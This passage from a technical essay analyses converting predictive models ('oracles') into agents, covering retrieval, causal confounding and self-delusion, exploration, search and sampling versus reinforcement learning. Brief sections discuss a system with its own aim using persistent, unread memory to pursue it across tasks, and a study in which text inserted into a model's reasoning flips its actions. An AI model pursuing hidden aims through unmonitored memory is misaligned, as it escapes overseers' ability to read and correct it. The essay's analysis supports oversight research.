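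*Latent Cache Flow* (2026) notes that the method of Fu and colleagues also assumes that both models read the same text. The method therefore does little for an oracle at step 7 that was never given steps 1 to 6.

Passing information between steps is simpler when a scaffold calls the same model each time, because copies of a model can share caches without a connecting network. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proves that a model produces the same output whether it receives its predecessor's cache or its predecessor's output directly. The scaffold could save the cache at the end of one step and load it at the start of the next, so the oracle would continue where it stopped.

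Many developers can't do this, because they rent models through services that accept only text. A saved cache also doesn't get around the length limit, since it grows with every token. It makes supervision less safe too, because nobody can read the numbers in a cache, while someone supervising an oracle can read the questions and answers that pass from one step to the next. Belcak and colleagues list readability as one of the merits of written notes.

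### Long contexts, shared files and retrieval

The simplest way to avoid losing information between steps is to send the oracle the full record each time. Some models now accept a million tokens, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Sending everything preserves all the text so far, but not any reasoning that the model never wrote down, and it makes every step slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that reusing 900,000 tokens of stored context costs $0.45 per request with Claude Opus 5. At the same rate, 100,000 tokens would cost $0.05, so 200 steps at a constant length would cost $90 with the longer context and $10 with the shorter one. Writing a fresh summary of the full record for each question would be even slower and more expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* puts the price at $13 and the delay at 26 minutes or more for a history of 800,000 tokens with Claude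 Fable 5.

Shared files can reduce the information lost between steps. A model that has summarised a long series of coin tosses may lose the result of the 400th, but it can look it up if the scaffold saved the series to disk. Belcak and colleagues stored long documents as files and let models read the parts they wanted. Across seven tests, Claude Opus 4.5's scores ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than when it received the whole text at once. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found, however, that every search method it tried still did worse on average when a question arrived in pieces, partly because the pieces led the search to different documents.

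Retrieval matters most when the surroundings are too large to describe. An office computer system may contain millions of records, and Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* that its state may not fit faithfully into one prompt. They had a model predict what the system would return after a proposed action, such as changing a customer's record, without carrying the action out. Before each prediction, the model could look up facts in the real system up to six times using read-only commands. An agent then used the predictions to compare up to 16 plans and choose one.

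On average, the chosen plans succeeded 40 percentage points more often than those chosen with a method that put a description of the system into a single prompt. Retrieval does not account for all of this gain, because the model could also run short programs on what it found, and success fell when the researchers removed that ability. The method still beat a model trained to predict such systems by 12 points.

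The paper also proves why it helps to choose each look-up after seeing the last. A customer's record may name an account, the account a policy, and the policy an exception that decides the case. If there are D look-ups in the chain and each leads to one of K possible items, a model that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 reads. A scaffold that has to choose all its reads in advance needs at least

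(1 − δ − 1/β) × K^D,

where δ is the tolerated rate of error and β is the number of bits in the final item. With three look-ups, ten possibilities at each, a 10% error rate and a ten-bit item, that is 4 reads against 800. The bound assumes that nothing hints at the right path, and a scaffold written by someone who knows the office would need far fewer than 800. But it would need to be a much more elaborate scaffold than the few lines that make conversion look cheap.

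### Whether a system that fetches and remembers is still an oracle

An oracle that can look things up loses much less information between steps, but it also makes more of the decisions. A model that only reads a company's files is arguably still an oracle, since it doesn't change them. A model that searches the internet is a less clear case, because a search sends text to someone else's computer, and that text could include private data or instructions. Reading is harmless only if engineers ensure that the read commands can do nothing else.

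*Computing with Agentic Oracles*, though, would count the office model as already agentic, because the model chooses its own look-ups and decides when to stop. By that standard, repairing the lost information is a step in converting the model to an agent.

Memory that persists across tasks and users raises a separate concern, because an oracle's answer today can shape its answers next month, perhaps without anyone reading what it stored. If the system had an aim of its own, it could pursue that aim over many separate questions, which is much harder for an oracle that starts each task afresh. Notes that last for one task, like those in the coding tests, are enough for an oracle to finish an investigation such as the search for the shop's fault, and a person can read and delete them afterwards.

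Owners therefore have little reason to accept the risks of permanent memory just to avoid losing information within a task. The large gains from retrieval in the office tests are a good reason to add it. A rule that permitted oracles but did not cover retrieval would allow a system to choose its own evidence and carry out all ten steps of the shop's investigation, leaving only the final edit to someone else.

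## Predicting events versus predicting the effects of one's own actions

A scaffold can give the predictor every fact it has and still get a bad answer, because the probability of a crash when drivers brake can differ from the probability of a crash if the scaffold makes the car brake. This is true even with unlimited data and a perfect predictor.

Suppose a data set records 1,000 moments of motorway driving. In 100 of them, the driver saw an obstacle ahead that the data set leaves out.

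| | Driver braked hard | Driver did not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 90 moments, 9 crashes | 10 moments, 8 crashes |
| Clear road | 45 moments, no crashes | 855 moments, no crashes |

A predictor given only data on braking and crashes estimates P(crash | brake) as 9/135, or 6.7%, and P(crash | no brake) as 8/865, or 0.9%. A car that used these figures to avoid crashes would never brake.

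If an engineer forced the car to brake at all 1,000 moments, about 10 of the 100 obstacles would lead to a crash, because braking drivers crashed in a tenth of the cases with an obstacle. P(crash | do(brake)) is therefore 1%. If the engineer disabled the brakes instead, about 80 of the 100 obstacles would lead to a crash, so P(crash | do(no brake)) is 8%. Braking makes a crash one-eighth as likely, even though crashes were seven times more frequent in the raw data when drivers braked.

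The obstacle is a hidden common cause, or confounder. It makes drivers brake and it also makes crashes more likely. If h stands for the hidden cause, a for the action and o for the outcome, then

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | h, a) × P(h | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | h, a) × P(h),

where each sum runs over the possible values of h. The formulas differ only in the last factor. Seeing a driver brake is evidence of an obstacle, but making a car brake is not.

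Using the second formula requires knowing that h exists and influences a. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states that, in general, even complete knowledge of how often events occur together does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions without causal assumptions. Correct causal assumptions are not enough either if the model has the frequencies wrong.

### The prize-or-frog problem

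Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show how this affects a predictor that starts to act. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let Θ be the number of the box with the prize, A the box opened, and O the result, which is +1 for the prize and −1 for the frog. Then

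P(Θ = 1) = P(Θ = 2) = 1/2,

P(A = a | Θ = θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise,

O = +1 if A = Θ, and −1 otherwise.

A predictor watches many games without learning what the expert knew. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there, so P(Θ = 1 | A = 1) = 1 and P(O = +1 | A = 1) = 1. These predictions are all correct when the expert is the one choosing the box.

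Next, a scaffold uses the predictor in place of the expert, without any information about where the prize is. The predictor draws a box at random from P(A), say box 1. The scaffold adds "opened box 1" to the record and prompts the predictor for the outcome. The record looks like one of the expert's, so the predictor again assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same for box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

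The correct calculation treats the pick as an intervention. The position of the prize had no influence on it, so P(Θ = 1 | do(A = 1)) is still 1/2, and

P(O = +1 | do(A = 1)) = (1 × 1/2) + (0 × 1/2) = 1/2.

Watching more games would not help the predictor. In another game, a host could wait for the player to choose a box and then put the prize in it. Records of the two games would be identical, since the choice and the prize always match, but in the second game opening box 1 guarantees the prize. The predictor can work out whether the right figure is 1/2 or 1 only if it knows what causes the match.

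With a single pick, the only harm is overconfidence, because neither box was a better choice. The error does more damage when the game continues. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one that pays out 75% of the time and four that pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows which machine is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model then imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

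Say the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, change by a factor of

(0.6/0.1) × (0.25/0.75) = 6 × 1/3 = 2.

The model treats the loss as evidence against machine 3 but treats its own choice as stronger evidence for it, so the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33% after a loss. A model that learned only from the result would lower it to about 8%. In two of three runs of 20 rounds, the self-deluding model settled on a wrong machine, and in one of these it played machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times in all. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended all three runs playing mostly the best machine. Three runs alone are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains why more play does not correct the error.

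### Asking what a successful expert would do

The scaffold could instead have the predictor predict what an expert who went on to succeed would do. This changes nothing in the prize-or-frog problem, because the expert always succeeds. P(A = 1 | O = +1) is still 1/2, and the predictor still assigns probability 1 to the prize after its own random pick.

Ortega and colleagues give a more general reason. Choosing a goal is an action, and it provides no evidence about the hidden facts that determine whether the goal can be achieved. If a user asks for actions that get the prize out of box 1, a predictor conditions on that outcome and infers that the prize is in box 1, even though the request doesn't affect where the prize is.

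Some engineers have built agents by training a model, such as the Decision Transformer (2021), on records of past play. The model learns to predict each action from the situation and the return, which is the total reward that followed. The engineers then give the model a high return as input and carry out the actions it predicts. This turns a predictor into an agent with almost no extra components.

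Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that such a model mistakes luck for skill. In their simplest example, the training data come from a player who chooses among three actions at random. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5, and the other never pays exactly 1. If a user asks for a return of 1, the model predicts the first gamble with probability

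(1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1) = 1/3.

It gambles a third of the time and gets an average return of about −0.17, although another action guarantees a return of 1. The games that ended with a return of 1 include all the winning gambles and none of the losing ones.

The player chose at random, so there is no hidden common cause here. The error comes from conditioning on a result that depended partly on chance, and more data does not remove it. In a simplified version of the number puzzle *2048*, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the model. The method works if the chosen result carries no information about luck, as in a game without chance, where a sequence of moves that won once will win again. Paster and colleagues argue that most standard tests were of this kind and so hid the problem.

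The proposed fix, ESPER, sorts past games into groups so that knowing a game's group gives no information about its chance events. It then trains the model on each group's average return instead of each game's own return. In *2048*, where the best possible score was 1, this raised the result from 0.57 to 0.81. ESPER requires a reasonably good model of how the environment responds to actions, so it gives up part of the saving from starting with a simple predictor.

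A scaffold can also avoid the problem by predicting outcomes from actions instead of actions from outcomes. Karnofsky's short program predicts the result of each action and chooses the action with the best result, which in the gambling example is the safe one. But the program relies on P(o | a), so it is open to the original error whenever the data come from people who had information the model lacks.

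### When the error disappears, and how to train it away

If the model can observe where the prize is, then P(O | Θ, A) = P(O | Θ, do(A)), and it can safely imitate the expert. There is also no error if no hidden cause influences both the action and the result. Ortega and colleagues add that observations are often rich enough to reveal the hidden facts. A good camera on a car can detect the obstacle that made the human driver brake, and a chess program has access to the whole board.

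This makes retrieval more valuable than it appeared when forgetting was the only concern. By looking up customer records before predicting the effect of a change, the office model also turned hidden causes into observed ones. This works when the relevant facts are on file, but it works less well in medicine, where a doctor may prescribe a strong drug because a patient looks very ill and record only the prescription.

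If the cause remains hidden, further training can remove the error only if it takes a particular form. At each step the model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the model according to how little probability it gave the expert's choice, but the game continues from the model's action. In the prize-or-frog problem, the model would open box 1, find the frog half the time, and learn that its own picks are not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching, and prove that a model with enough capacity and training ends up treating its past actions as interventions and their results as evidence.

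The expert has to be available during training to give corrective feedback in situations created by the model's own actions. Recordings can't provide that feedback. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording does not show what happens next. An engineer could splice in another recording that begins with box 1, but in that game the prize was in box 1. The difficulty remains even if the recordings contain every possible sequence of events. Without a live expert, someone has to supply assumptions about what the hidden cause might be, and in 2021 Ortega and colleagues did not know how to build such assumptions into this kind of training.

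A model that predicts the effects of its own actions also has more to learn than a passive predictor, because it must treat an action it took and the same action taken by someone else as different events. A history of three events with two possible values each has 2³ = 8 versions for a passive predictor, but 4³ = 64 if each event could be either an observation or an intervention. In a conversation, either party might produce any given word, so the model has to learn both versions of every word. It needs examples of both observations and interventions, though a network that generalises well will not need examples of every history.

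### Language models and their own text

A scaffold that feeds a language model's answers back to it makes self-delusion possible at every step. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that offers cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and offers cheeseburgers again at the next question. Its first answer was a guess, but it stays in the record as if someone who knew the menu had written it. Laban's team found something similar in real models, which kept relying on answers they had given before they had all the facts. Self-delusion could explain this, but the team did not test for it.

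Training after the base stage changes how models process their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is low when a model is confident about the next token and high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. The base version of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same entropy on its own text as on text by other models. The version trained for conversation had much lower entropy on its own text, especially when the text appeared as the assistant's turn.

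This effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at 70 billion. OLMo 3 is an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Its versions first showed the effect after the developers trained the model on example replies, and the effect grew during two later stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Training on fixed examples, without a live expert, was therefore enough to make the model respond differently to its own text.

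But a model can recognise its own text and still treat it as evidence. Lower entropy only means that the model continues its own text more confidently, which a self-deluding model would also do.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models discount their own statements. In a grid task, the researchers interrupted a model's reasoning and inserted a sentence, in the model's voice, claiming that another look at the grid showed that a different move was correct. The grid had not changed. When the model had been giving its eventual move a probability below 70%, the inserted sentence switched its preferred move every time. When that probability was 95% or more, the sentence still did so in 62.5% of cases. This shows that a false statement in a model's own reasoning can easily change what the model does next. It does not isolate self-delusion, since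 a person might also trust a note in their own handwriting that says they have checked.

*From AGI to ASI* reports that self-delusion and several other weaknesses have become less of a problem in newer models. It leaves open whether this improvement will continue or whether some of these weaknesses will eventually block progress.

Even an unconverted oracle can face the same problem, because its answers are actions. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. An answer of 90% might attract enough money to make 90% correct, while an answer of 10% might scare investors off and make 10% correct. To find out which answers would prove correct, the oracle has to predict the effect of giving each one, without treating its own optimistic answer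 as evidence that the business is good. Heitzig's solution, intended for the Scientist AI proposal, is to report a range of probabilities fixed by a mathematical rule, so that the oracle cannot choose between self-fulfilling answers. A good oracle therefore needs some ability to reason about interventions.

### What passive data can teach

A model trained only on records can sometimes learn to find out what its actions do. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network only to copy an expert in a game with five linked quantities, A to E. The links changed from game to game. The player first had five turns to set each quantity and watch the others, then had to make one of them as large as possible.

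D never affected E in the training games, even indirectly, but in the test games the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network carried out the experiments, detected a kind of link it had never seen, and used it to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules based on correlations. In a version with ten quantities, of which five mattered in any one game, it also learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had not seen before.

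This result is compatible with the prize-or-frog problem because the expert in Lampinen's games starts out as ignorant as the network and chooses each move based on results in the record, whereas the expert with the boxes relies on a fact that never enters the record. Whether passive data are enough therefore depends more on whether the record contains the information the expert used than on who acted.

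Text from the internet includes both kinds of record. Lampinen and colleagues point out that scientific articles and accounts of debugging describe interventions, their results and the reasons for them, and that these are still records of interventions even though a model only reads them. They tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to alter objects to discover whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, and the model could then solve games in which the third was rewarded, but only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

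Even so, the network in the five-quantity game had to intervene during the test, because watching was not enough. The causal structures were also small. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that learn by acting to develop more reliable strategies than models that learn only from records.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove what a successful decision-maker must have learned. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment, and who has to assess their risks correctly without retraining. Richens and Everitt measure a decision-maker's regret, δ, which is how far its results fall short of the best possible. If δ is zero under every one of a large set of interventions on the environment, the decision-maker's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the full causal model of everything that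 affects success. If δ is small, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional to δ. They prove this by varying the mixture of interventions until the best decision switches from one option to another, then calculating the underlying probabilities from the points where it switches.

The theorem covers decisions that do not themselves change the environment, such as diagnosis and classification, so it applies more directly to oracles than to systems that steer a car. An oracle that gives good answers under all those changes has learned the causal structure. Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model supports good decisions for any goal defined on the same variables, with no further data, so such an oracle would be relatively easy to convert. But the theorem does not show that ordinary training produces one. If the data fit two causal structures equally well, more training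 on those data will not reveal which is right, and high accuracy under familiar conditions is no evidence that the model has learned the right one.

Recent tests suggest that language models have trouble inferring causes from correlations alone. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) extended an existing test of this ability from 7 variables to 24 and found that performance got worse as the problems grew. It also shows that when two causal structures predict the same observations, setting one variable and checking whether another changes can be enough to tell them apart. A system that can request this experiment has a large advantage over one that can only reason from existing observations.

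Nobody has yet established how far the records that language models learn from can replace such experiments. One open research question listed in *From AGI to ASI* is when third-party experience is sufficient in practice for learning to plan and act without encouraging self-delusion.

### Collecting data before the goal is known

A system built for one job can gather only the data relevant to that job, while a general predictor needs data that will serve whatever goal its owner chooses later. Reinforcement learning theory offers a way to calculate how much more data this takes. In reward-free exploration, a learner first explores an environment without any reward. It then receives a goal and must plan without collecting more data.

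Suppose the environment has S possible states, with A actions available in each, and the final plan may fall short of the best by at most ε. If the learner knows the reward from the start, it needs to estimate one number for each action in each state, namely the average value of what follows. This takes about 1/ε² samples. If the goal is still unknown, it needs the probability of every possible next state, because the later goal might depend on exactly the states it has misjudged. Estimating S probabilities together takes about S/ε² samples. The totals are roughly

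S × A / ε² for one known reward, and

S² × A / ε² for any reward that might come later.

These bounds match the best known worst-case bounds, apart from factors for the length of each attempt and some logarithmic factors. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, not knowing the goal multiplies the data needed by 1,000.

But this exploration is needed only once, and the same data can then be used for every later goal. By these bounds, exploring once would take about as much data as training separately for 1,000 unrelated goals. Real environments also have regularities that a learner can exploit. The same physics applies on roads in different towns, so a driver does not have to learn each road from scratch.

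Unlike a predictor trained on a fixed record, a reward-free explorer can choose where to look. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this freedom makes agents better at learning as well as at acting. Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within 1 kilometre an hour, the speed at which a car starts to skid on a bend, and knows only that it lies between 0 and 100. Testing random speeds would take on the order of 100 attempts, but seven are enough if each test halves the remaining range. In general, reaching an error of ε in such a problem takes on the order of log(1/ε) samples instead of 1/ε.

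Few real problems are as simple as finding one threshold, but fixed records have a second weakness: experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of how such mistakes unfold. A model trained on good drivers has very few examples of skids to learn from and may respond badly to its first. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which took it into positions that the human games did not contain. This kind of learning is harder to set up and can need much more computing power, and Gwern accepts that it sometimes uses data less efficiently.

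Training a model to act does not necessarily make it good at choosing what to learn. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed language models in three simulated environments without giving them a task, and measured what share of the things worth discovering they found. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning on specific tasks. Converting a predictor into an agent by rewarding it for finished tasks may therefore make it better at those tasks but worse at exploring. An agent trained from the start on the same rewards could well have the same weakness, in which case conversion would not be the cause.

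A system can also choose its data and leave the experiments to a person, as Karnofsky's tool does. For the car on the bend, the system would make seven requests to a test driver, which would add perhaps an afternoon. If a person had to approve and relay every move for a program that learns Go by playing itself, training would be too slow to be practical.

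## Planning with a predictor: search at answer time or further training

Suppose a predictor, given any situation and a single action, returns the right probability for each possible result, even where hidden causes shaped its training data. A car using this predictor still needs to plan ahead, because moving into the left lane gains nothing in itself but may be the only way to reach an exit a kilometre away.

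The system can do the computation for planning at every step, by searching through possible futures before it acts, or its owner can do most of it in advance, by training the system to produce good plans without a search.

### Exhaustive lookahead

Say the car has 10 possible actions, each action has 10 possible outcomes, and the plan covers 5 steps. The scaffold asks the predictor about all 10 actions in the present situation. Each has 10 outcomes, so there are 100 situations the car could be in after one step. The scaffold asks the same questions about each of those, which makes 10,000 situations after two steps, and after five steps there are

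(10 × 10)^5 = 100^5 = 10^10

branches. The scaffold scores the situation at the end of every branch and then works backwards. In each situation one step from the end, it averages the scores of each action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and keeps the action with the best average. That average becomes the score of the situation, and the scaffold repeats the process one step earlier until it reaches the present. In symbols,

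V_n(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, do(a)) × V_(n−1)(s′),

where V_n(s) is the value of situation s with n steps left, and V_0 is the final score.

If one query returns all ten outcomes of an action, this takes about a billion queries. At the tenth of a cent per query assumed earlier for the car, a single decision would cost a million dollars. Looking one step further would cost a hundred times as much.

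The scaffold needs far fewer queries when different branches lead to the same situations, because it can store each situation's value and reuse it. If only 1,000 situations can ever arise, 10,000 queries cover every action in every situation, however far ahead the system looks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, calculated the exact value of each move in this way for FrozenLake, a game played on a small grid. Storing values helps less with a motorway or a company's files, which will rarely be in exactly the same state twice.

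### Sampling, value estimates and policies

Sampling replaces the full list of outcomes with a few drawn at random according to their probabilities. With two draws per action, the five-step search has 20^5 branches, or 3.2 million. The scaffold can also try out a few whole plans instead of searching the tree. Sixteen plans of five steps need only 80 queries. Sampling requires no training, but its estimates are noisy. Halving the error in an average takes four times as many samples, and a few dozen samples will usually miss a disaster that happens one time in a thousand.

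A learned value estimate predicts how well things are likely to turn out from a given situation, so the search can stop early. If the car looks two steps ahead and estimates the rest, it considers 10,000 branches instead of ten billion. To train the estimate, an engineer needs many situations paired with their eventual results. Those results depend on who was acting, so values learned from cautious drivers may be wrong for a car that drives differently.

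A learned policy narrows the search by selecting which actions to consider. Training it requires examples of good actions, which can come from experts or earlier searches. If the policy selects two of the ten actions, the five-step search again has 3.2 million branches. With two selected actions, two sampled outcomes for each and a value estimate after two steps, only 16 branches remain. AlphaGo combined a learned policy and a learned value estimate with search. Either component can be wrong, and the search will miss any good action that the policy never selects.

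### Errors over many steps

Real predictors make mistakes, and mistakes add up over a long plan. If each step is right with probability p, the errors are independent and the system never corrects one, the probability that all n steps are right is p^n. For 99% accuracy over 100 steps,

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% accuracy the figure is 90%, and at 90% accuracy it is about 0.003%.

Both assumptions affect the result substantially. If a predictor errs only on icy roads, and one trip in 100 is icy, 99 out of 100 trips may go perfectly even though 1% of all steps are wrong. If the system repairs nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%.

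Much of what training on long tasks provides seems to be the ability to recover from mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on tasks that take several turns, then compared the trained and untrained models' next actions in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in a programming task. When the researchers had just inserted a wrong action, those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. Continuing from those positions, the trained model finished 51.3% of FrozenLake games and 38.5% of programming tasks, while the untrained model finished 38.6% and 22.9%.

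Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to success on a whole task. In the programming task, the reward for finished work rose by 0.331 during training, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage also shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed only a few turns, because recovering from a mistake takes turns. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the number of turns during training. Recovery also depends on the mistake being reversible, and a payment to the wrong account may not be.

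### How search picks out the predictor's mistakes

Suppose a navigation system compares 100 routes. Its predicted travel times are accurate for 99 of them, but the last route runs through a closed tunnel. The predictor doesn't account for the closure, so it rates that route ten minutes faster than the rest. A driver who chose at random would take the closed route one time in a hundred, but a planner that picks the shortest predicted time would take it every time, even though the predictions are accurate for 99% of the routes.

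Small random errors have a similar effect. If 100 routes take equally long and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of one minute, the route that looks best will look about 2.5 minutes faster than it is. With 10,000 routes, the gap is nearly 4 minutes. So a wider search can find a plan that looks better but isn't. The errors are likely to be largest for actions that nobody took in the training data, and a search will consider those too.

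In the office tests described earlier, Li and colleagues found that extra candidates helped much less when predictions were poor. With a predictor that was given one fixed description of the system, choosing among 16 plans rather than taking just one raised the average success rate from 13% to 23%. With a predictor that looked up facts as it went, the rate rose from 48% to 67%. Predicting each result four times and combining the answers helped further, and brought the success rate closer to that of agents that could try every plan for real. Combining predictions cancels random errors, but if all four come from a model that lacks information about the tunnel closure, they will all favor the same wrong route.

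Replanning limits the damage from forecasting errors. The system carries out only the first action of its plan, observes the result and searches again. An error in the forecast for step five does no harm if the system corrects it by step two. If each step is forecast with 99% accuracy, a five-step forecast is entirely right about 95% of the time, and the system never has to rely on a longer one. Replanning requires a new search at every step, which is hard to do when the system must act by a strict deadline. It also can't undo a mistaken first action.

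Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, tested looking one step ahead in simulated conversations where each party had a private goal. One language model drafted its next action, a second predicted how the other party might react, and the first then revised its draft. A judge scored how well the first model met its goal on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding the prediction raised scores for most pairings of models, by up to 18%, but left some unchanged and lowered others.

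Skill at acting and skill at predicting turned out to be fairly separate. On its own, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 4.52, but using them as predictors led to almost the same scores, 6.34 and 6.36. Zhou and colleagues looked only one step ahead to limit cost and accumulated errors, and left open whether looking further would help.

### What the untrained model can already do

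Training avoids the search by making good plans more likely to come out first time. How much it has to teach depends on how much planning ability the predictor has already. Researchers often estimate this with pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

so a task it solves 1% of the time has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts.

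*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts per problem grew. On one mathematics test, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the working for the 25 hardest school-level problems that the untrained model had solved, they found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

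Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to follow lines of reasoning it could already produce, but does not add new ones. Training on the output of a stronger model, known as distillation, can add them. If they are right, a predictor already has much of the ability needed to plan, and converting it mostly means drawing that ability out.

But pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is correct, so it reflects usable performance only when failed attempts do little harm and the correct one can be recognised. Writing a program that has automatic tests meets both conditions. A car gets one attempt at each junction, and the owner of a system that answers open questions may be unable to tell which of 256 answers is right.

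### Sampling as a substitute for training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to draw out the ability without training or a checker. A likely token may lead only to unlikely continuations, so their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4. This makes answers that are likely as a whole much more likely.

A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why this resembles planning. Each answer has two tokens. One possible answer starts with A and has probability 0.44, and two start with B and have probability 0.28 each. Ordinary sampling therefore starts with B 56% of the time. Low-temperature sampling, a common technique, sharpens each token's probability separately. With a power of 2, the weights are 0.44² = 0.19 for A and 0.56² = 0.31 for B, so B becomes even more likely. The method instead squares the probabilities of whole answers, which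 gives 0.19 for A and 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16 for B. This makes it more likely to start with A, which leads to the single most likely answer.

Nobody can list every possible answer of several hundred tokens, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything from there, and keeps the old or the new version according to how likely it finds them. It does this ten times per block. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, were:

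| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low-temperature sampling accounts for most of the gain and takes no extra computation. The full method does nearly as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics and better in programming, which the reinforcement learning did not cover.

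For an answer of T tokens, written in blocks of B tokens with N rewrites each, the method generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as usual. With N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length, so at the same settings an answer ten times as long would take 88 times as many tokens as usual.

Karan and Du note that answering a set of questions with this sampling method takes about as much computation as one round of training on a set of the same size, if training makes eight attempts per question. Ten rounds of training on 7,500 questions would therefore take about as much computation as sampling answers to 75,000 questions, ignoring the computation needed to update the model. Training is the better choice only for an owner who has more than roughly that many questions to answer.

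Later work has made the method more efficient. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. A paper that shares Karan and Du's main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), rewrites from points where the next token was uncertain instead of from random ones. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates computation on uncertain points. It describes another approach, which multiplies each token's low-temperature weight by a factor for the quality of what could follow. This factor serves the same purpose as the value estimate in a search. In the example above, it is 1 for A and 0.5 for B, which turns 0.31 into 0.16.

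*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for Karan and Du's method on 120 harder problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a base model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3%, while Karan and Du's method brought no consistent gain over ordinary sampling. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may have hurt the method, since the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%. But even on easier problems, the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training in the three models tested.

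The researchers then had the untrained model write the answers, and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, cut the score to 4.5%.

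Training changed only a small number of decisions, but the untrained model could not have found them by following a simple rule. Substituting the trained model's decisions doesn't avoid training either, because it requires consulting the trained model at every token. At 256 attempts, the untrained and trained models scored about the same (61.6% and 61.4%), as Yue and colleagues would expect, while the mixture of the two reached 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

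### Tasks that need several actions

A mathematics problem is an easy case for a predictor because solving it requires no outside information. However, an agent asked for the nationality of a film's director has to find the director's name before it can search for the nationality.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions of this kind, allowing 64 attempts at each question and up to five searches per attempt. The model solved 77 questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after. Training the same model to imitate expert solutions to the same practice problems reduced the number to 73. The score in mathematics, which the training left out, stayed at 84.

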